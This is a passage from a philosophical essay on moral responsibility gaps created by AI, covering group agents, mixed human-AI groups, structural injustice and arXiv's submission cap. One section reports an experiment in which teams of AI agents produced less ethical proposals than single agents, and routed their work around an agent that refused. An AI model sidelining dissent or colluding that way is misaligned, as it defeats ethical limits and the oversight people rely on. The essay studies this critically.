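The problem is hard to avoid by changing the decision procedure. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes Braham and van Hees's result that, for committees like this one, any procedure that has no responsibility gap and doesn't fragment responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. If that member were the AI, it would be formally responsible, but there would still be nobody to blame, assuming that machines can't deserve blame.

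Jiang and Naumov prefer to look one step further back for a responsible individual rather than blame a group. In a hypothetical case, factories A, B and C on a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. They decide in turn, knowing the earlier choices. A holds back, then B and C both dump. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might have dumped anyway, and by C's turn the fish were already doomed. But by holding back, B could have guaranteed that if the fish died, C would be responsible. B is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each party acts once, in turn, tracing responsibility back like this always identifies a responsible party. They see this as an advantage over blaming B and C jointly, which lets each point to the other. But like their definition of a gap, the method doesn't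 take into account what the parties knew, and the party it identifies may be a machine.

### The parallel between companies and machines

List applies the theory of group agents to AI because he sees both as nonhuman agents that can do more harm than the humans involved deserve blame for. He suggests that a group agent is an AI system whose hardware is social.

He holds that people are responsible for what a group agent does only to the extent that they played certain roles in it. They may have knowingly and willingly carried out the act, as a manager does, authorised it, as a board does, or designed the organisation. For an AI system, the corresponding people are its operator, its owner or regulator, and its maker. The system can still do harm even if all of them have done their jobs conscientiously.

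Before anyone can hold the company or the AI system itself responsible, List requires it to meet three conditions.

1. It can judge its options as right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
2. It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
3. It has control over which option it takes.

Animals may be agents, but they fail the first condition. A well-run company can meet it through, for example, an ethics committee and a compliance department. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back. List thought in 2021 that no AI system met the condition yet, but that nothing about electronic hardware rules it out. Language models can now discuss the rights and wrongs of a decision at length, so conversation alone is no longer much of a test. The condition also requires that the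 system's moral judgments govern what it does.

List therefore argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself meets the three conditions or legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Whichever of them is responsible may need to be backed by assets or insurance. For AI that can't be a moral agent but that people still want to use, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even without being at fault. He also discusses a recorder like those in aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct how the system reached a decision. The aim is to stop people from escaping the consequences of risky decisions by saying that "the algorithm did it".

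Transferring liability gives victims someone to sue and owners a reason to make their systems safe. But a representative who pays for a harm that no one could have foreseen is liable without being culpable, so any gap in blame remains. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* similarly argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy can't close the gap in responsibility for the commitments its words create. A tribunal could make Air Canada compensate a customer for what its chatbot had told him, but that doesn't settle whether the airline had made him a promise.

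Building a moral agent might close the gap in blame, but it is much harder. List describes two approaches. Engineers could program moral rules into the system, which would make it easier to check in advance, but morality is extremely hard to write down as rules. Or they could train the system on examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgment but would make its reliability harder to verify.

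*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects the idea that the system itself can be a wrongdoer. It compares AI to the muscles, sinews and ligaments of an organisation, which increase what the organisation can do while all the responsibility stays with humans. This is a sensible rule for dividing up duties, and it would discourage officials from blaming the software. But an organisation can't assign culpability the way it assigns duties. If every official did their job well and the system still did harm, none of them would deserve blame just because they had been assigned responsibility for it.

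### Mixed groups

A mixed group is a group agent that has both humans and AI agents as members. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox asks when such a group is culpable. He starts with the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk, and the state then covered it up. Many doctors, managers and politicians did wrong, but each may have contributed little, under pressure and with a limited understanding of the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only the state was fully culpable for the catastrophe.

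He expects companies and states to fill many of their posts with AI agents. His argument about what happens then has five steps.

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has none, so it isn't guilty of anything.
2. AI agents, at least for now and in the near future, don't have it either.
3. A group can have it through its human members, and need not lose it when AI agents join them.
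4. But an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could bring that grasp to bear on that act.
5. So a mixed group is culpable for an act only if humans played an appropriate part in bringing it about.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. A company might employ thousands of decent people and still not be culpable for what its AI agents do in a department that none of those people can influence. Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles humans must fill. In the discharge committee case, it would presumably matter whether the doctors saw the result before the patient left and could reopen the decision. If the hospital's computer printed the discharge papers as soon as the votes were in, the doctors' moral grasp could not have affected the outcome.

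A company that replaces people with AI agents could be culpable for that decision, even if it is not culpable for each thing the agents go on to do. People in the company would have made the decision, and they could see what it put at risk. So although the excuse seems to reward a company for removing human moral judgment, it would be complete only if nobody had ever been in a position to see the danger.

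Someone might propose blaming the human members of a mixed group as a group of their own, instead of blaming the mixed group. Storrs-Fox replies that many possible mixed groups, though not necessarily all, contain no human group agent. His example is a company's left-handed employees. They probably aren't a group agent, because they have no goals as left-handers and only the company as a whole coordinates them. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not change that. The reply is convincing for a firm whose people work together only through the machines. It is weaker for a firm whose human directors still meet and decide things among themselves, because those directors are already organised.

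He also suggests that there will often be reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, as far as possible. Whatever an AI agent does as a member is then an act of the group, which can be culpable for it. But by his own argument membership isn't enough, because humans must also fill the right roles. The requirement would also be hard to apply to private use, since a man who has an AI agent answer his letters doesn't obviously form a group with it. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, treats a user and such an AI as one extended human being, whose responsibility may shrink if the AI undermines his autonomy.

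*Find the Gap* gives a reason to doubt that people will often fill the right roles. Modern organisations divide the work behind an autonomous system among so many people that those involved are rarely in a position to answer to anyone the system harms.

### Organisations of language models

An experiment with teams of AI agents gives some idea of what the right roles might be. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single language models and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised clients on problems such as raising a bank's profits, in scenarios based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final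 proposal. The other two were software projects. In one, treating a patient for sepsis cost eight times as much as discharging them, so a program could save money by missing cases.

On average, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model in the main results, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the team's on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, but it was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out all refusals. On a task about social media growth, the single agent scored 6.53 and the team 3.41.

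Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the division of labour. Agents that worked on a narrow piece of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that were still cooperating.

The scenarios deliberately set profit against ethics, and the models date from 2025. The ethics score was a language model's rating of how well a proposal followed principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a narrower standard than being ethical. But human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same difference in a sample of 74. These results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members would alone. They are a practical parallel to the discursive dilemma, which shows by arithmetic that a group's decision can depart from its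 members' views.

These teams included no humans, so on Storrs-Fox's view the teams themselves were not culpable for anything, though a company that used one might be. Adding a human would not necessarily change this. The other agents could route their work around a human specialist who objected, as they did around an agent that refused. A human who wrote or approved the final proposal would be harder to bypass, but would see only what the agents passed on. Simple forms of review did not close the ethics gap in the experiment, so final approval by a human may not be enough either.

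### Borrowed moral grasp

Philosophers still dispute whether a company can be a moral agent, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes. One objection is that a company has no moral understanding of its own and only relies on its members'. List answers that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the company responds to moral reasons. Relying on its members' understanding does not in itself seem to disqualify a company, since a person responds to a reason only because of what her brain cells do, and none of them understands it.

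Companies also lack feelings, and some philosophers think that an agent must be capable of certain emotions to be responsible. Piovarchy, in *Attributionist group agent responsibility*, replies that a group is blameworthy if it denies that certain facts are moral reasons, because this is an objectionable attitude towards the people affected, regardless of what the group can feel. He sees it as a further advantage that his account, unlike others, doesn't excuse a group whose structure makes it do wrong repeatedly. Storrs-Fox's mixed groups gain an excuse of that kind when no human is in the right place. But Piovarchy's test may count too many things as blameworthy. A hiring program that ignores every letter from a woman also seems to treat her merits as no reason to hire her, but few people would blame the program itself.

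In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots could never be responsible, because a product of engineering can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. They also deny that group agents can be responsible. Founders design companies, but a company's members can later rewrite its rules for reasons of their own, so a company is not much like an engineered product. This defence of company responsibility relies on the human members, so it doesn't apply to a team made up only of AI agents.

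Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best case for thinking groups can deserve blame casts doubt on the standard view that groups have no moral rights. Anyone who finds it absurd that a company could have moral rights therefore has some reason to reconsider whether it can deserve blame.

### Whether blaming the group shields individuals

If the company is to blame, its managers may hope that nobody looks further. In the experiments by Meier and colleagues, people who blamed one party more blamed the other less, which suggests that blaming the company could shield its managers. However, the parties in those experiments were humans and machines, not companies and their staff.

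Blaming individuals can also shield companies. *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility* argues that in public health, appeals to people's responsibility for their own choices have blocked many calls for companies to make their products less harmful. In Tempe, the courts convicted the driver and prosecutors cleared the company. Neither kind of shielding follows from the idea that groups can be culpable. Storrs-Fox thinks it is right to hold the state responsible for the blood scandal and many individuals responsible for their parts in it. As a practical safeguard, a reviewer whom List cites suggests barring people guilty of misconduct in a company from practising their profession.

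### Which systems are organised enough

Many human-AI systems include parts that nobody has organised into a whole. The driver, the car and the authority in charge of the roads all had a part in the Tempe crash, but it is hard to see them as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does.

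Their example is actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The actor picks whatever action the critic scores most highly, and the critic aims only to make its scores accurate. Neither aims at the real reward, but the two together behave as if they did. Jørgensen and colleagues also distinguish trivial agents from the rest, because anything can count as pursuing a goal if the goal treats every outcome as equally good. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least some different circumstances.

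Uber's self-driving division passes the test easily. It wanted to run more cars, cut its crews to do so, and changed its software and staffing after the crash so that it could resume testing. Adding Arizona and the driver, Vasquez, to the group makes the predictions worse. If Uber had given up, Arizona would not have looked for another way to test an unfinished self-driving car on Tempe's roads at night, and Vasquez would presumably have looked for another job.

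Passing this test is not enough for blame, since the actor and the critic pass it too. But Uber also seems to meet List's three conditions. Its managers could judge whether testing with one operator was acceptable, they had recordings of inattentive drivers, and they could have put the second operator back. Because people decided to cut the crews, Storrs-Fox's condition holds as well. Uber could therefore be culpable for that decision even if no single manager deserves much blame.

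The idea that a system can be a wrongdoer applies to companies, hospitals and public agencies in which people can apply moral judgment to what the AI does. It does not apply to a team of AI agents alone, at least while such agents lack moral understanding, or to a driver, a car and a road authority, however badly they work together. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that every responsibility gap that AI creates is either a problem of many hands or one of collective agency. Loosely organised systems fall under the problem of many hands. They can be unjust or unacceptable, but they are not agents that anyone could blame for it.

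## Harm produced by rules and structures without a wrongdoer

A set of rules can harm people even when everyone follows it honestly, so checking only for broken rules won't reveal the harm. The political philosopher John Rawls explained why in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), an article about punishment and promises.

### Justifying a rule and following one

Rawls imagines a boy who asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, he needs a different answer, such as that prisons protect the public. A judge defends J's sentence by what he did, while a legislator defends the institution of punishment by its effects. Neither can use the other's kind of reason, so a judge may not jail an innocent man to deter robbers, and a legislator can't defend a cruel penal code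 by pointing out that judges apply it accurately.

Rawls also invents an institution he calls telishment, in which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think this would deter enough crime. Telishment would give officials a dangerous power, and whenever someone went to prison, the public would wonder whether he was guilty. So a critic can reject telishment without finding an official who has abused it.

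Critics of AI systems can argue in the same way. Suppose a hospital uses a program to score how much care patients need, and a clerk invites everyone who scores above 90 to a special clinic. If a patient who scored 85 asks why he wasn't invited, the clerk can tell him his score and the cut-off. That explains her decision, but it doesn't show that 90 is the right cut-off or that the score measures need. A critic can say that the clerk applied the rule correctly and that the rule is bad. The clerk may agree and tell her managers so, but while her job is to apply the cut-off, her objection doesn't give her a reason to invite him. Rawls did not mean this distinction between a rule and its application to protect existing institutions, and he thought people could be as radical as they liked if they aimed at the practice itself and the public's acceptance of it.

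Rawls's argument is strictest for rules that define the act they govern. Without the rules of baseball nobody could strike out, so a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best for everyone must be joking. Most rules about using AI don't define the act, since doctors referred patients to clinics long before anyone gave patients scores. Rawls accepts that anyone may ask whether a rule of thumb fits the case at hand. A clerk who can see that a patient is gravely ill therefore can't fully excuse herself by citing his score.

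A drought can also harm people without a wrongdoer, but people don't call it unjust. People keep a social structure going and could change it, so those it disadvantages can ask for a justification. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, base their account of justice on the demand that those who exercise power justify it to the people subject to it. They draw on Rawls's later work, which made a society's main institutions, taken together, the primary subject of justice.

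### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the most influential account of how an unjust structure can arise without wrongdoing, above all in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She can't afford anything near her work, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance. She can't pay, so she and her children may become homeless. Everyone she dealt with may have treated her decently and obeyed the law.

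Young calls a situation structurally unjust when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes give others power or a wide range of opportunities. Young doesn't deny that Sandy could have trained for a better job before having children, but thinks this has little bearing on whether the situation is unjust, which depends on whether anyone should be so exposed to homelessness.

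Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. The liability model assigns it to an agent who voluntarily caused the harm, which clears everyone else. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process is responsible, but this doesn't imply that they are at fault. They have a duty to others to help change the process, and they have to act together because nobody can change it alone. Under this model, shoppers share responsibility for conditions in the factories that sew their clothes, and so do the workers in those factories.

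Since this responsibility can cover millions of people, Young names four grounds for deciding how much each should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A large clothing brand has power over its suppliers. Most shoppers have little power, but the arrangement privileges them by giving them cheap clothes. The workers have the strongest interest in change and know most about what is wrong. A union or a university has collective ability because its members can already act together, for instance by refusing to buy from a supplier.

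### Whether contributors get off too easily

In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli object that Young's model asks too little of contributors to injustice because it is concerned mainly with future results. Suppose a company could cheaply improve conditions at its suppliers but does nothing for 20 years. If only the future counts, it now owes no more than a newcomer with the same power and profits, and a company that foresees this has a reason to wait. The model also seems unfair to other contributors. If one country has wasted its money on its military, it has less left to spend on helping workers, so more prudent countries would have to pay more. Young could avoid these results by holding people responsible for past failures, but Barry and Ferracioli think this would bring her view much closer to the liability model.

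One reply is that Young meant her own model to supplement the liability model, as Lin and Chen (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*. A company that ignores its duty for 20 years has done a wrong of its own, and the liability model can deal with that. Himmelreich and Lim likewise allow that some contributors may be blameworthy, and that those who contributed more may owe more. The reply works, but it means Young can't keep political responsibility entirely free of blame, as she wanted, because a duty that people could ignore for years without deserving any blame would hardly be a duty. She can still make the narrower claim that people may owe something because of their part in an unjust process before they have done anything blameworthy.

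Barry and Ferracioli also think that Young makes liability too narrow. In her view, a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without their act, and a single shopper rarely meets this condition. But suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires merge and destroy it. Both are liable, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire. This shows that Young's condition is too strict, but not that shoppers deserve blame, because buying a shirt is not normally wrong in the way that setting fire to a house is.

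Barry and Ferracioli want money and effort from contributors, so they don't need shoppers to be blameworthy. They would ask this of anyone who helps to sustain unjust rules, can find out about better ones and could act without great sacrifice. Himmelreich and Lim reach a similar position with the example of someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop and should pay for the repair, even though he deserves no blame. So the two sides largely agree that blameless people can owe something, and disagree mostly about whether to call this liability and how much past conduct should count.

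Another objection is that Sandy's story does have wrongdoers, namely the politicians who decided how much to spend on social housing and whether investors could leave flats empty, and the supporters who backed them. This is often true, so we should look for culprits before concluding that a harm has none. But the politicians are at fault only if their choices left people like Sandy in a position that nobody should be in, so we have to judge the structure before we can judge them.

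### Harmless acts that add up

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argues more generally in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2013) and *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) that interactions among people and programs can each be morally neutral and still add up to something good or evil.

Suppose a clinic releases 40 appointments at seven each morning, and patients begin to use AI assistants that book within seconds. Nobody notices if three patients do this, but if 40 do, everyone who phones at five past seven finds nothing left. Those who miss out include people who are too ill to set up an assistant, even though each of the 40 only asked for an appointment they needed.

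Floridi proposes holding every agent causally relevant to such a harm fully responsible by default, whatever it intended. Here that means the 40 patients, the clinic, the assistants and their makers, each responsible for the whole harm rather than a small share. He draws on strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, and on back-propagation, which sends an error at the output of a network back through it so that every part can adjust. He also relies on common knowledge. If everyone knows in advance that all of them will be responsible for the outcome, and knows that the others know it too, each has a reason to prevent it.

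Holding every contributor fully responsible has some promise as a way to change behaviour. The clinic could keep half of the appointments for callers, and the makers could limit how fast their assistants book. But the patients can do very little, and it seems absurd to hold a sick man fully responsible for shutting out the callers. Kiener's view is more plausible in his case, since it makes contributors answerable only if they had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Floridi can also excuse him, because his default allows exceptions, but he then needs a principle for granting them. Young's grounds of power and collective ability would be good candidates. The incentive also fails if nobody can foresee which harmless acts will together cause harm.

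### Bias in medical AI

Himmelreich and Lim describe a real counterpart to the hospital scoring program: software that American hospitals used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In 2019, researchers found that Black patients were less likely to get this help than white patients who were equally ill. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected, when they should have made up more than 46 per cent. The program had no racial bias in predicting what patients would cost, but its designers had used cost as a stand-in for need. Since the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

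Himmelreich and Lim offer several explanations for the lower spending, including stereotypes doctors have absorbed without noticing, longer journeys to hospitals, and Black patients' distrust of medicine. None of these results from one person's decision, so they call the injustice structural.

By contrast, identifiable people chose to use cost, and they could have compared the scores with how ill the patients were, as the researchers later did. They may have been careless, and this supports Barry and Ferracioli's suspicion that supposedly structural harms often have culprits. But the designers' carelessness would explain only why the program reproduced the lower spending on Black patients, not why hospitals spent less on them in the first place.

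Lin and Chen find similar patterns at every stage of developing medical AI. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers take most of their medical training data from patients in three states. Rich hospitals can use the finished program to assist their doctors, while poor hospitals may have to rely on it because they have too few doctors. So a program can be equally accurate for every group and still help sustain an unjust arrangement.

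Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone involved shares responsibility for AI bias, from the heads of technology companies to people who use the services or leave the decisions to others. They recognise that this is too vague to tell anyone what to do, so they use Young's four grounds to narrow it down and recommend steps for each stage of development.

Among people with arthritis of the knee, patients of colour and poorer patients report more pain, and the standard way of grading X-rays leaves much of this difference unexplained. Pierson and colleagues trained a program on X-rays from a diverse group of patients, using the pain that patients reported instead of doctors' grades. It explained much more of the difference, which suggests that the standard had missed physical causes of pain. The researchers questioned the standard itself and didn't have to find a doctor who had graded an X-ray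 badly.

### A shared duty to question the rules

The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel thought that people who can discuss problems with one another are jointly responsible for discovering those problems, talking them through and making sure that someone is given the task of solving them. He thought this duty comes before any particular person's job, because people rely on it when they decide who should do what. Buddeberg (2026) applies his idea to AI in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Young also asked people to question accepted norms, but her model starts from an injustice they contribute to, whereas Apel's duty applies even before anyone has found one.

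Some injustices in AI are easy to miss. Buddeberg cites the book *Feeding the Machine* (2024), in which Muldoon, Graham and Cant describe the people who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. They often work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Few users know how much human labour their AI depends on, so most don't think to ask what they owe those workers.

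Buddeberg also wants people to question the standards by which they judge AI, which in Rawls's terms gives every citizen a share in the legislator's job. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is meant to balance fundamental rights against the promotion of innovation. Buddeberg asks how much weight innovation should have in that balance, whereas a company's lawyer asks whether its product complies with the Act. She raises the question because innovation looks more like an economic aim than a demand of justice, though she grants that there are political arguments for it, such as that competition has helped to keep democracies secure.

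This duty faces the problem of many hands, because when something is everyone's job, each person can leave it to the others. Buddeberg relies partly on institutions such as the EU's AI Office, and partly on pressure from workers and the public. She acknowledges that many people probably follow their own interests, and that the companies that most need questioning have a great deal of control over the social media where people would question them. She replies that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. That seems right about whether the duty exists, but the chance of success does affect how much time a person can reasonably be expected to spend on it.

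### The arXiv cap

A dispute over arXiv's limit on submissions offers a test of these ideas. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, often before journal review, and volunteer moderators check each submission before it is posted. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes the increase partly to AI tools. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

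The overload seems at first to fit Floridi's description well. A researcher who uses AI to write code and then posts one sound paper harms nobody, and arXiv allows this if the author discloses the AI use. The paper is one of about 40,000 that month, which generate on average less than a quarter of a support ticket each but together overwhelm the moderators.

However, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complains of authors who split one study into several papers. If Dietterich is right, some of the harm does have wrongdoers, because these authors waste volunteers' time for their own benefit and could easily know it.

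The two accounts are compatible, and the cap's first month gives a little evidence that heavy submitters are not the whole problem. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each submitter can't hold down the total if more people submit. But heavy submitters may also have got round the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies only to whoever submits a paper, so co-authors in a large collaboration can take turns. No one knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

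Authors who flooded arXiv with poor papers did wrong, but careful authors who posted sound ones did not. arXiv had already applied the liability model to the first group in May 2026, when it announced a one-year ban for people who submitted careless AI-written papers. The cap applies to everyone and implies no fault. The backlog is probably not a structural injustice in Young's sense, since waiting a few weeks to post a paper doesn't subject anyone to domination or stop them from using their abilities. Her grounds for assigning duties are still useful, though. arXiv has the power to change its rules, authors who produce papers quickly with AI gained most from the old ones, and delayed authors have an interest in reform. Universities have the collective ability to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they post.

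How fair the cap is to careful authors depends on how much they publish and with whom. Someone who posts one or two papers a month gives up nothing and may get a quicker decision. Someone with three good papers in the same month has to hold one back unless a co-author can submit it, so the cap is hardest on people who work alone. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. A mistaken rejection therefore uses up half an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi's main criticism of the policy is that the moderators' time, rather than the amount of science people do, now determines how much enters the record each month.

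An author whose third good paper is turned away can fairly complain about the rule but not about the moderator who applied it, just as a batter called out after three strikes has no complaint against the umpire. arXiv could have chosen a different rule. Moderators used to limit heavy submitters at their own discretion, which let them make room for someone both prolific and careful but took time they no longer have. arXiv could instead raise the limit for authors with a record of sound papers. That would favour established researchers over newcomers, who since January 2026 have already needed an endorsement from an existing author.

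As a stopgap, the cap seems fair enough. It delays some careful authors' papers, but the flood was also delaying careful authors, even those who posted only one paper. This defence weakens the longer the cap lasts. A researcher who works alone and finishes three good papers a month would have 12 unposted papers after a year.

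## The argument for judging the system instead of the individual

arXiv could limit submissions without first deciding which authors had done wrong. Some philosophers would deal with most harm involving AI in the same way: judge the arrangement, change it, and stop looking for someone to blame. Others want people to judge the arrangement first, or alongside the individuals.

### Replace, come before or accompany

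The strongest version of the thesis is that evaluating the system should replace investigating individuals. The American philosopher Bruce Waller, who denied that anyone ever deserves blame, held this view about social problems in general. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) applies it to AI. In her proposal, she rejects both deserved blame and blame that only aims to improve future behaviour, but she leaves open whether people could do without the concept of moral responsibility altogether.

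A more moderate version of the argument is that people should evaluate the system first. They would still ask who did wrong, but only once they knew what the system had demanded of the people in it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp don't put it this way, but their view of autonomous machines suggests a similar order. If the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is acceptable, people need to settle that before they can say whether a designer or regulator was at fault for allowing it.

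The mildest version of the argument is that people should examine both the individual and the system. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that an action belongs to a whole association of people and machines, so people should trace responsibility through all of it, including the people whose judgment went into the model. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about rescue teams that work with robot swarms, looks at the team and its organisation as well as the individual operator.

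In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, the economist Dan Davies uses an example from a book by Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart to give four explanations for why the space shuttle Challenger broke up after its launch in 1986. People at the company that made its boosters had ignored warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. The company and NASA had communicated badly about the risk. NASA used to cancel launches over any concern, but had begun to cancel them only if someone could identify a specific danger. It was also competing for money with a missile defence programme, so it had a reason to keep to its schedule. Davies thinks all four can be true at once, and that the one people choose depends a lot on whom they want to hold responsible.

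### Gogoshin's case against blame

Gogoshin's argument has six parts.

1. Blame is worth keeping only if it secures goods that people can't get as well without it.
2. The main goods are responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and the repair of harm already done.
3. Blame secures these goods unreliably and sometimes gets in their way.
4. Other practices can secure them better.
5. AI makes it harder to blame anyone, but doesn't threaten the goods themselves.
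6. So people should stop trying to rescue blame, and should take control of AI before they deploy it.

Gogoshin reaches the two goods by surveying what philosophers have thought blame is for. Daniel Dennett thought the threat of punishment deters roughly rational people from misbehaving. Victoria McGeer thinks blame teaches people to notice moral reasons, and Miranda Fricker thinks its point is to make wrongdoers feel remorse. Others see it as a protest, or as a way to adjust a damaged relationship. Gogoshin thinks all of these serve good behaviour or repair, which in turn help people trust each other and cooperate. She does not count retribution as a good, so anyone who thinks wrongdoers simply ought to suffer can reject her argument at the start.

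Gogoshin's evidence that blame works badly is mixed. The philosopher Hanna Pickard found that people with addictions change their behaviour more readily when others hold them responsible without blaming them. Wrongdoers who are poor may be unable to make amends, and others then blame them for that too. But she also points out that a driver may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty, without caring whether he hits anyone. The penalty has failed to educate him morally, but pedestrians are as safe as they would be if he cared.

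She takes her example of a better practice from Waller's account of the carmaker Toyota. In its early years, Toyota fired assembly workers who made mistakes, so workers hid their mistakes and cars left the factory with several defects each. Later it thanked workers who reported problems, asked for their advice and looked for deeper causes, and it became known for reliable cars. The story is plausible, but Toyota changed several things at once, and giving workers a say might have improved the cars even if managers had kept blaming people for carelessness.

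Gogoshin then considers two ways AI might threaten the goods. The first is that nobody can rely on a machine that doesn't care about moral norms. She replies that people can measure, at least roughly, how often it fails and restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. The second is that after a machine does harm, there is nobody to hold responsible. She replies that people already come to terms with harm done by children and animals, and that human wrongdoers often give apologies that repair nothing. The comparison with children supports her argument less than she thinks, because when a toddler hurts someone, people usually ask whether the parents were responsible.

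She proposes that "legitimate stakeholders" should take "front-end control". They must fully endorse a deployment, knowing what the system does, how often it fails and the range of ways it can fail. They must also consent to it morally, which depends on how necessary the AI's role is and how far it serves the public interest. Having agreed to the risk, they deal with the consequences together and treat mistakes as chances to improve. Waller called this kind of commitment "take-charge responsibility", which a captain has for a ship whether or not the captain would deserve blame if it sank.

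Gogoshin doesn't specify who the legitimate stakeholders are, and the public needs institutions through which to approve a system before it is adopted. Even with the stakeholders identified and the institutions in place, the endorsement has to be informed. Suppose a company tells the stakeholders that its system fails once in 10,000 cases, when its own tests found one failure in 100. Their endorsement is then worthless, and someone at the company deceived them. Gogoshin wants front-end control to protect people from bad actors, and she allows that people may still want to hold each other to account for some mistakes. But her proposal can't work without inquiry into individuals, because someone has to find out who lied about the failure rate.

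### Dropping the word "responsibility"

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argued in 2022 that the word "responsibility" is too imprecise for analysing the use of AI. It comes from the simple situation of one person answering to another for what he did, as a defendant answers to a judge. People now also use it to mean deserving praise or blame, being liable for compensation, or having a duty. Heinrichs compares the word to a Swiss army knife, which is handy for small jobs but can't replace a full set of tools. Because the use of AI involves many people in different roles, he thinks moral analysis should examine each relation between them separately.

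Heinrichs applies this to Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He asks whether the commander had a duty to prevent this, whether she deserves blame, whether the victims' relatives can make a claim against her, whether the manufacturer had to warn the army, and whether a political leader was wrong to buy such weapons. He has little doubt that each question has an answer once the details are known. He thinks a responsibility gap appears only if people treat the weapon as half an agent, which can act but can't be held responsible.

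The same approach implies that a technical explanation of an AI system's output can't justify that output. A log may show what caused a hospital program to reject a patient, but only people can justify the rejection, by explaining why they chose its training records and used the program for that decision.

More exact terms help because they make it possible to say that Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's mistake without finding a culpable employee. But the answer to every one of Heinrichs's questions could be no. The commander may have been careful, the manufacturer honest and the leader well advised, and the relatives could still ask whether an army should fight with weapons like that. Heinrichs complains that people rarely examine what engineers, managers and officers did, so he would improve inquiry into individuals, which leaves room for evaluating the system as well.

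*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also calls the responsibility gap a mirage that comes from treating AI as a partial agent. It concludes that accountability stays entirely with humans, including operators, who must verify what the system does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cautions that operators who supervise in name only can't explain or prevent much, and that rules requiring a human to approve each decision may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility away from designers and institutions.

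### What happened when airlines and hospitals stopped punishing mistakes

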